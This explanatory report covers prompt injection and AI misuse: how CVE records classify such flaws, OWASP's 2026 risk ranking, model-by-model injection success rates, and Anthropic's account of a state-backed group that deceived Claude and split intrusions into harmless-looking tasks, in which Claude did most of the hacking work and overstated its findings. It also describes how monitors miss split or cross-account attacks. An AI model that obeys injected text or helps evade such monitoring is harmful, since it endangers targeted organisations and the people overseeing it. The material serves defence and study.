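Amazon's record for Kiro Web, its hosted service for developing software with AI agents, appeared on 25 November 2026 as CVE-2026-136267. A stranger could prepare content that the agent repeated to the user, and commands in it could then run in the user's development environment. According to the record, this was possible with particular models, and Amazon names five as examples, but only in the prose description. The structured part, which scanners use, lists Kiro Web and a range of dates. This did no harm here, because Amazon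 fixed the service itself and customers had nothing to do. With installed software, two companies could run the same version with different models and face different risks, while their scanners reported the same result. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the list from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, contains one such case, a 2025 record for the coding assistant Windsurf that describes an attack on version 1.10.7 in one mode with one model.

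The chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, a tool for monitoring computer systems, could reveal its system prompt to a user with an account. The record, CVE-2026-126767, covers every version up to 1.0.0 and lists no fixed one. It has a medium score of 5.3, for a small loss of confidentiality, but how much that loss matters depends on what the system prompt contains. A password in the prompt would make the leak serious, though the guidance might then point to a different type. If the prompt contained only working instructions, the main harm would be the one described in the record, that knowing them helps an attacker prepare further injections.

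IBM's record, CVE-2026-124158, lists only CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection, but has nothing to do with prompts. It dates from 3 December 2026 and concerns IBM i, an operating system for business computers. A user with an account could gain an administrator's powers because the system called a library (a file of shared code) without specifying exactly where to find it. The listed type is probably a one-digit error for CWE-427, which covers programs that search for code in places an attacker can control. A record for a Johnson Controls installer seems to contain the same error, because it describes an attack on the order in which a program searches for files. An automatic count of prompt injection vulnerabilities would include both flaws.

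A search for CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection, would miss EchoLeak, one of the best-documented prompt injection flaws. In August 2025, INCIBE listed it under CWE-77, command injection. Microsoft's current record, as GCVE reproduces it, uses CWE-74, an even broader type that covers injection of any kind. A search for CWE-74 and everything beneath it would also return a great many flaws unrelated to AI, including SQL injection.

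The figure of 32 reflects how people filled in a field, with at least one clear error and one notable omission, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, did not rely on that field and instead had a system of AI agents sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 0.52%, or roughly 670 records, as attacks on AI itself, and another 1.05% as traditional flaws in the software around AI. The 670 records include attacks other than prompt injection, and the sorting depends on the agents' judgement, so the total is not directly comparable with the 32. Still, the two figures suggest that CWE-1427 captures only a small part of the catalogue's information about attacks on AI.

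### Vulnerability, weakness or means of delivery

In November 2025, two security researchers disagreed publicly about what prompt injection is. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argued that it is usually a means of delivery. He estimated that in about 95% of cases, the flaw is what the application lets the model do afterwards. He describes an email assistant that leaks data in three ways, each of which needs a different fix even though the injected text can be almost identical. If the assistant loads an image from a stranger's server, the developer can restrict images. If it sends an email without asking, the developer can require the user's approval. If it requests a web page whose address contains the data, the developer can allow only web addresses that the user supplied.

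The distinction affects whether researchers get paid. Thacker, who reports flaws to companies for rewards, complains that they reject separate flaws as duplicates because each report mentions "prompt injection". He acknowledges his financial interest, but the engineering argument holds without it, because a team that closes the second report as a duplicate leaves the second flaw unfixed.

Thacker's own exception is a bigger problem for his view. He accepts that prompt injection is a vulnerability in some cases, such as an AI system that reads security logs and raises alarms. An attacker who can write text into the logs might get it to ignore a real break-in. This does harm even if the system never sends anything or calls a dangerous tool, because the company relies on its judgement. The only complete safeguard would be for a person to check every log entry, and then the company wouldn't need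 the system. Thacker's estimate that such cases make up about 5% isn't based on a count, and the share will grow if companies let models make more decisions without review.

Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied a day later that a vulnerability need not have a patch. He compared prompt injection to the exposure the Pope accepts when he walks among crowds, as his work requires. The people who protect the Pope still have to count that exposure as a risk, because they would stop looking for alternatives if they dismissed it as part of the job. Similarly, calling the model's confusion a vulnerability might encourage new designs, such as signed instructions. Miessler added that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him a solution would probably require a fundamental advance in computer science.

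Miessler also cites the precedent of SQL injection, which everyone classifies as a vulnerability and which also comes from confusing instructions with data. This doesn't contradict David C, because Miessler is comparing the causes of the two problems and David C their fixes. Miessler considers prompt injection the worse problem because human language has no equivalent of a parameterised query. But the precedent supports him less than he suggests, because the CVE record for a SQL injection flaw lists the application that built the command carelessly, not the database, which behaved as designed.

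NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for giving a model its own CVE identifier: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users repair it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no, because any model that takes unrestricted input is open to the same families of attack. The exception is a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned, because users could identify that particular model file and replace it.

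Kiro Web partly supports the view that only applications should get CVE records, because Amazon assigned the identifier to the application and fixed the problem there. But the record also shows that models differ in ways that matter to an attacker, so "all models are susceptible" is too coarse. A company choosing a model for its agent would benefit from knowing which models made the attack possible. If only applications get records, that information appears in a sentence of prose or not at all.

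Much of the dispute disappears if "weakness" and "vulnerability" keep the meanings they have in the two lists. The model's inability to separate instructions from data is a weakness. A product has a vulnerability if an attacker can use that weakness to do harm, and the hostile email is the means of delivery. The records for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha fit Thacker's account closely, since both give the cause as tools that ran the model's commands without a list of permitted commands or human approval. Thacker's log reader is still open to dispute because its weakness and its vulnerability are practically the same thing.

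### What the CVE Program has decided

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They do not mention prompt injection. However, the authorities that assign CVE identifiers cannot refuse one solely because a product uses AI, and if they remain unsure after a reasonable effort, they should assign one. OpenAI (2025) applies a similar test to its own products, with a policy that covers externally reported technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

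Under the CVE rules, bypassing a detection method that is imperfect by nature, such as an input filter, should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A researcher who only rewords an email until a classifier accepts it would probably not receive a CVE identifier. EchoLeak qualified for an identifier because it exposed data.

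Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable application gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, a single identifier must cover them all. The rule was not written for language models, but applying it under Thacker's view would lead to separate records, each with its own fix. David C's view, taken literally, could lead to a single record covering every application that gives a model untrusted text. That record would match a large share of modern office software and list no fixed version to install. Where authorities are uncertain, they should assign separate identifiers, which is also the more useful result.

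The CVE program has discussed more specific guidance. *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran, reports that AI and vulnerability specialists formed a working group in August 2024 to decide which aspects of AI systems should qualify for identifiers. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for companies that release products with AI. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) record that the draft addressed prompt injection and that the group located most problems in applications rather than models, as NVIDIA does. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

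No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The CVE Program has meanwhile shifted its attention to AI as a tool for finding flaws. This was the subject of the July forum, which had more than 700 registrants, and survey answers there mentioned prompt attacks only in passing. The program is also running a 2026 pilot that sets expectations for AI companies that report flaws. The shift is understandable, since participants described report volumes at least ten times higher than before, but it leaves each authority to decide prompt injection cases by general rules.

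### Patched products and an open weakness

Individual prompt injection flaws can fit the catalogue well. GitLab, a software development platform, had one that let an attacker extract the contents of a private discussion. The record in CIRCL's list gives the exact ranges of affected versions and the versions customers should install. As with Lavish, a scanner can find this flaw and an update can remove it. Companies that ignore CVE records because they believe prompt injection can't be fixed would miss repairs like this one.

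Two fixes to Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools that developers give to agents, show the limits of such repairs. A record from August 2026 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw that let a crafted prompt bypass the requirement for human consent and run code. Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5. In October, Amazon published another record, for a flaw that let a crafted prompt turn off the masking of passwords and other secrets, and fixed that in version 0.8.6. Both fixes were worth installing, but neither changed how the model reads a prompt, so any other safeguard that a prompt can switch off would need its own fix.

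An attack may not need a catalogued flaw. If a company gives an assistant permission to read incoming mail and send messages without approval, an attacker can misuse both permissions by sending a hostile email, even while every program works as documented. The company's scanner would report that all its software is up to date. To find this risk, the security team has to examine who can write into the assistant's prompt and what the assistant can do without approval.

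## How often prompt injection happens: OWASP's 2026 incident count

Nobody knows how many prompt injection attacks companies suffer. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, compared practitioners' opinions with thousands of recorded incidents. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models, but it would not have been in the top ten by number of incidents.

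### How OWASP made the list

OWASP (2026) credits the list to hundreds of AI security experts. Earlier editions relied entirely on expert judgement. The project's co-founder, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that for this edition the team also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. The team built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to classify.

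The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of people who work on these systems. They gave the incident data enough weight to move a risk by a tier where it differed widely from the vote, but not enough to reorder the whole list. The table shows the resulting order alongside the 2025 ranks, which come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary that quotes the OWASP document at length.

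| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, data set or component from a third party is unsafe |
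| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or disrupts the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong but credible answer influences a decision or an action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users obtain the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the search technology behind retrieval |
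| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software handles the model's output unsafely |

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data matched more clearly on it than on any other risk that moved. OWASP's advice, like David C's, is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit what it can do when that happens. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more and more approval steps. He thinks an agent needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. That may suit an agent that maintains software, but it helps little after an assistant has emailed salary data to someone outside the company.

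Many of the people behind the list sell security products. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026), a column about the list, advises readers to keep both of his roles in mind. OWASP's announcement (2026) quotes supporters from Palo Alto Networks, Zenity and PromptArmor, which all sell protection for AI systems. Such companies may see more attacks than anyone else, so their votes have some value, but they also benefit when customers worry about prompt injection, which is a reason to examine the incident data closely.

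### First in the vote, outside the top ten in the count

The ranking limits how many of the 6,639 incidents could be prompt injection. If at least ten other risks had at least as many incidents each, and the classifiers put each incident under only one risk, then prompt injection accounts for at most one eleventh of the total, which is 603 incidents, or about 9%. The true number may be much lower.

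Another 1,075 records, more than this ceiling, had too little detail to classify. If prompt injection tends to produce vague records because investigators can't tell why a model acted as it did, leaving these records out could have changed its rank.

It is also hard to see how prompt injection kept first place under the published weights. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the count, so its score would be

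0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the only risk on which the vote and the data fully agree. If it came second in both, its score of 2 would have put it first overall. OWASP must therefore have used something more detailed than ranks, such as vote totals in which prompt injection had a large lead, or made an exception. According to Invicti, prompt injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. If that is right, practitioners' judgement affected the result twice, through the vote and through the interpretation of the data.

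OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". It argues that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). If so, the public count understates a risk that well-run companies spend real money to contain.

The opposite happened with misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incident count, and OWASP concluded that practitioners underestimate it. OWASP therefore treats many misinformation incidents as a sign of danger, but few prompt injection incidents as a sign of good defence. Both readings could be correct, but the count alone can't support the second, because it would also be low if attackers rarely tried.

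Wilson's own view makes the explanation harder to accept. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, defenders must be keeping the count low by other means, mainly by limiting what a model can access if an injection succeeds. Some companies certainly do this, but most probably don't, since OWASP made it the central recommendation of the list.

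### What OWASP counted

A vulnerability database records flaws rather than attacks. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has one CVE record although nobody has reported malicious use of it, and it would still have one if criminals had used it against a thousand companies. Counts from such databases therefore depend on how many flaws researchers find and publish, and they leave out most agents that companies build for their own staff. A database of harms comes closer to counting attacks, but it includes only those that somebody noticed and described.

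The records are also hard to sort because the risks on OWASP's list overlap. EchoLeak was prompt injection because it began with a hostile email, and sensitive information disclosure because it could expose company data. It could also count as improper output handling, since the data left through an image that the browser loaded automatically. Invicti notes that this risk now explicitly covers programs that fetch outside material named in a model's output. Someone who had to file EchoLeak under one risk could justify any of the three.

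Prompt injection would be undercounted if the classifiers tended to sort incidents by result. A short public record often describes what leaked but includes little about the text that caused the leak. If prompt injection is usually a means of delivery, as Thacker argues, the resulting harm would be recorded under another name. The vote avoids this problem because practitioners can rank prompt injection first precisely because it leads to leaks and unwanted actions. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what people worry about and the data measures what has caused harm. On this account, the two results hardly conflict, because practitioners ranked a cause and the databases mostly recorded consequences.

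OWASP could check this by having experts read a random sample of the incidents already filed under disclosure, excessive agency and output handling, and count how many began with hostile text in a prompt. If a quarter of them did, prompt injection would probably belong in the top ten by incident count too.

### What a low count could mean

For actual attacks, the number that ends up in a public database as prompt injection is roughly

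records = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share reported × share filed as prompt injection.

Very different numbers of attacks can produce the same incident count. In a hypothetical case, attackers make a million attempts and one in a thousand succeeds, which gives 1,000 successful attacks. If companies notice half of these and report 40% of what they notice, and the database classifies half of the reports as prompt injection, the result is 100 records. A thousand attempts with a one-in-ten success rate also produce 100 records if companies notice and report every success and the database classifies each one correctly. Readers therefore can't tell from the count whether the threat is large but mostly contained or small and fully recorded.

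Each explanation for the low count makes one of these factors small, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defenders stop most attacks | Company logs contain many blocked attempts and few successes, and companies with weaker defences suffer more |
| Companies miss successful attacks | Searches of old but complete logs uncover thefts that nobody had noticed |
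| Companies keep attacks quiet | Confidential surveys and regulators' files contain many cases that are absent from public databases |
| Databases file the attacks under other risks | Experts who re-read the records find hostile text behind many leaks |
| Attacks are still uncommon | Decoy mailboxes and websites, set up to attract attacks, receive few |

Missed attacks are a serious possibility because an attack like EchoLeak leaves almost nothing for ordinary security tools to find. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) also cites a finding by the security company Obsidian that traditional tools routinely miss agents gaining privileges they should not have. This finding comes from a vendor and concerns a related problem, so it supports the point only indirectly.

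There is some evidence that companies keep incidents to themselves. In an October 2026 survey of 501 US IT and cybersecurity professionals, reported by Cross, the email security vendor IRONSCALES found that most enterprises deploying AI agents had already had a security incident involving one. OWASP's public round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026, as Claw Times describes it, documents only eight major incidents with agents and generative AI. Even if the round-up leaves out smaller incidents, most of those the respondents reported must have stayed private.

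However, neither source is specifically about prompt injection. The round-up includes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude as a tool to automate their preparations. Cross's example of an agent incident is a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating, with no human attacker. Professionals who answer "yes" to a question about incidents with agents may also be thinking of accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

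The European Cyber Resilience Act will make some concealment harder. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Penalties reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Constantin points out that the law applies to products, not to how companies deploy agents. A supplier would have to report a vulnerability like EchoLeak if criminals exploited it, but the rule would not cover a company that lost data to a hostile email because it had given its own agent too many permissions.

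### Attempts outside the laboratory

The clearest example of attempted prompt injection is the set of hidden prompts from 31 companies that Microsoft found behind website buttons, though Microsoft did not measure how many assistants followed them. The prompts sought recommendations, which is a nuisance but far less serious than stealing files. The count also depends on where Microsoft looked, so it is weak evidence of how common such text is on the web as a whole.

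Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. People build tools when they expect to repeat an attack, and a tool lets less skilled buyers attempt it. This makes it harder to believe that attacks will remain rare, but the sale of a tool isn't evidence that anyone has used it successfully, and plenty of criminal software does less than its sellers promise.

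The thefts in the best-documented cases, EchoLeak, GeminiJack and SearchLeak, took place in researchers' demonstrations. These show that an attack could have worked on a real product, but not how many attackers are trying it.

### How often models obey injected text

Laboratory tests directly measure one part of the calculation, the share of attempts that succeed against a given model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a public test from November 2026, covers 22 models. PromptArmor advertises the test as having the highest success rates against leading models from every provider. The company sells AI security services, so it has an interest in alarming results, though it also publishes the low ones.

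The test builds on GDPval, a collection of professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor's software adds hostile text based on attacks its researchers have found in real products to the material for each task. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware (which locks files until the victim pays) and changing systems without permission. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort and used fixed rules to check whether the attack had succeeded.

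Attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.4%, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Gemini 4 Argon followed at 4.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 10.0% each, and Meta's Muse Wonder at 15.2%. Most other models, including all eight Chinese ones, were between 22% and 52%. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the highest rate, at 91.4%. Across the original 21 models, before PromptArmor added Gemini 4 Carbon, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases.

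Models from the same company can differ greatly. The table pairs some whose names indicate their order.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---:|---:|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |

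The improvements at xAI and OpenAI are far larger than the margins of error, while those at Alibaba and Z.ai are within them. Moonshot's later model did clearly worse than its predecessor. A company that upgrades its agent's model can't assume the new one is harder to fool.

The exact order near the top is less certain than it looks in the ranking. All the published rates are consistent with 210 results per model, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would be five successful attacks. Based on the label "k=5", these were probably 42 scenarios run five times each. If so, the real uncertainty is larger than the stated margins, because repeated runs of one scenario give more similar results than runs of different scenarios.

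Even a low success rate can be too high when attackers can retry with almost no effort. If each attempt succeeded independently at the measured rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success 22% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon and 65% of the time against Claude Fable 5.2. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because a model that resists a text once will often resist it again, but a real attacker would change the text after each failure. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a 14-model study that adapts in this way and changes one factor at a time, so that differences in results can be traced to a cause. Adaptive tests come closer to what a company faces from an attacker who targets it specifically, though a fixed set of attacks is better for comparing models on equal terms.

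None of these rates applies directly to an office assistant. PromptArmor chose attacks that work well, so its test doesn't measure how often the average hostile email succeeds. A finished product may also have filters around the model, though their accuracy is a separate question, and its permissions may make a successful injection harmless.

The rates do help to assess OWASP's explanation for the low incident count. Some of the newest models resist most attacks, which fits the explanation. But many models on sale today fail in a third of cases or more, so model resistance can't explain the low count. If many attackers were sending text as good as PromptArmor's, companies using those models would suffer regular thefts unless their other safeguards were excellent. More likely, skilled attempts are still uncommon, companies fail to notice the successful ones, or the databases classify them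 as leaks. OWASP may still be right to rank prompt injection first, since an attack that takes little effort and works on so many models can spread quickly. That ranking is justified by the harm the attack could do, and the incident count adds very little support.

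## An espionage campaign split into harmless-looking requests

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into other organisations. The attackers were Claude's own users. They deceived the model about who they were and what the work was for, and split the work into requests that each looked harmless. Unlike in EchoLeak and other indirect prompt injections, nobody hid instructions in a company's emails or documents. The campaign combined a conversational attack with malicious chaining.

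### What Anthropic reported

Most public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and later statements by its staff. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

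The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using Claude for defensive tests. In Anthropic's shorter summary, the operators instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Either story is hard for a model to check. Security firms do attack their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and a model that receives only text can't confirm that the client agreed.

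The group also built software that divided each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents were not told the wider purpose. The software kept track of progress and combined the results.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but published no calculation. In the first of its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples, so the published estimate must measure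 something other than time or include other work.

It does not seem to include building the software. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says this was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work.

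### How Anthropic noticed and stopped the campaign

Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said that an automated system raised an alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and that people began to investigate immediately. Anthropic runs several such systems, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are patterns security teams write to recognise malicious material. Graham did not identify the one that raised the alarm.

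Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI developers. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Claude worked fast enough that a lot could happen in two weeks. At the peak, it received thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary originally put the rate at thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later. The wrong figure still appears in other sources, such as Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*.

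### What outside researchers doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses or files, that help other companies recognise the same attacker. He also said that the techniques were ordinary and that existing tools could detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Companies without such agreements still cannot search their own records for the group.

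Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Klein's interview provides part of the answer on how often people stepped in. The question of which tasks AI accelerated matters more for judging the threat, because ordinary scanning software also works much faster than a person.

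Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it accepted. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group treats it as an acceptance rate in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, where he doubts that attackers could get a model to obey them 90% of the time when other users can't. Splitting the work may also explain why Claude obeyed, since it had less reason to refuse a task that looked routine.

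Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state-backed group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own, and suggested the group wanted attention. This is speculation, but if she is right, the two-week detection time is a poor estimate of how long a group trying to stay hidden could have continued.

These critics questioned how much of the campaign was new and objected that outsiders can verify little of it, but none showed that it did not happen. The number of targets, the share of the work and the detection time all come from Anthropic's description of its own records. Anthropic later published more about other cases. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its account of a Russian espionage operation names the malicious programs and has a section for indicators of compromise.

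### Why checking each message can miss the attack

In the example of the agent that publishes a list of absent employees, a check that reads only the request to publish "the list" has no way of telling what the list contains. It also cannot add up weak signs from several requests. Before a monitor reads anything, the odds of an attack depend on how common attacks are. Each request then multiplies those odds by *r*, the number of times more common that request is in attacks than in ordinary work:

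final odds = initial odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a certain kind of request is three times as common in attacks as in ordinary conversations. One such request raises the chance of an attack to only 0.03%, which is too low for a sensible company to block it. Nine in the same conversation would raise the chance to about 66% if they were independent signs. A check that assesses each message separately would still put the chance at 0.03% each time.

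The same calculation shows why the false identity was useful. A hired security tester might also make all nine requests, so among people who really do this work *r* is close to 1. Reading more of the conversation does not settle whether the user has permission, so the supplier would need outside evidence, such as a verified account or confirmation from the organisation under test.

### What a longer record can reveal

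A monitor with access to the whole conversation can assess the combined purpose of its requests. *TRACE* (2026) provides a scale for this. One level covers conversations that have become visibly harmful in direction, even though a helpful answer to the latest message would still be harmless. The next covers disguised requests that the model could answer only by producing something harmful. This distinction lets a company respond to the direction of a conversation without treating every sensitive subject as an attack.

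TrajSafe, a monitor described in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), can tell the assistant to ask about the user's intent, limit the detail of its answer or steer towards a safer goal instead of refusing. In one published example with five messages, it intervened on the two about secret surveillance and let the other three pass. One example does not establish a detection rate, but a question would inconvenience a legitimate tester much less than a ban.

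Checking the volume and timing of requests requires account records as well as the text of the prompts. A person can't type several requests per second for hours, but a legitimate agent can send them, so it is more useful to compare the activity with what the account normally does. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. This pattern helped Anthropic attribute the campaign, but keeping office hours would also have made the accounts look like those of an ordinary business.

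The order of tool calls can distinguish harmful activity from harmless activity made up of the same steps. An agent that looks up who is on holiday and then publishes a list may expose the names, but the same steps in reverse order are harmless. To tell the two apart, the monitor has to track what data each call returned and where the next call sent it.

Lee argues that oversight must connect related activity because the early stages of such attacks take place inside an AI supplier's systems, where the target's security team cannot see them. This is true of the planning, but Claude also searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, which could leave traces in their records.

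### Testing monitors that read the whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 conversations between users, agents and tools. These include 582 harmful tasks split into three to thirteen requests each, 583 harmless counterparts, and a separate set of prompt injections. Each monitor was a language model that rated suspicion from 1 to 10 as the conversation progressed. The table gives results for Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A flag counts as well timed if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the goal.

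| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged at the right time | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation | The purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable setting |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | Over 99% |

The message-only monitor missed 22% of the split tasks, while the monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation missed 4%. The message-only monitor did better than the theory might suggest, because an agent often has to do something visibly harmful at some point. It also read the agent's messages, which an input filter does not.

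That monitor failed on injections because it could not distinguish successful attacks from harmless cases, which contained the same hostile text but in which the agent had refused to follow it. Judging the agent's action solved most of this problem. Even so, with most of the models tested, monitors of this kind flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused a split-up harmful task at the first harmful step.

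Most badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag interrupts users before they have done anything harmful. A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the best monitor would raise about 105 alarms for each attack it caught.

Rereading a growing conversation also takes more computing. For *n* messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes (*n* + 1)/2 times as much text as one that reads each message once. For 70 messages, that is about 35 times as much, although software can reuse some of the earlier computation.

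The results may be optimistic because one model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and the attackers did not adapt to the monitors. For the timing measure, Pramod and colleagues also chose the best threshold after the fact, which they estimate raised Gemma's scores on split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average.

### Following an attack across accounts

A monitor that reads entire conversations can still miss an attack if the attacker divides it between accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against such attacks and cites Anthropic's case as an example. In the paper's tests, a standard monitor caught nearly all attacks split within one conversation but only about a fifth of those split between accounts.

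Their system begins with a standard monitor, which gives each new request a suspicion score. The software then turns the request and its conversation into a vector, *e*, and compares it with *c*ⱼ, the centre of each existing group of similar conversations. It chooses the group

*j*\* = argmaxⱼ ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩,

which is the one whose centre is most similar to *e*, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations. If the new request looks suspicious by itself, or if the group has collected enough moderately suspicious material from different sessions, a second check reads the related conversations together and allows or refuses the request.

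Comparing a request with *M* group centres takes much less work than comparing it with every past conversation. The cost per request is roughly

standard check + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*,

where *d* is the length of the vectors and *C* is the cost of the second check. The value of *q* is 1 when the system runs that check and 0 otherwise. For about 99% of requests, the added delay was negligible.

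Brown and colleagues mixed simulated attacks on security exercises with harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents. They counted an attack as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the system refused at least once.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
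| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

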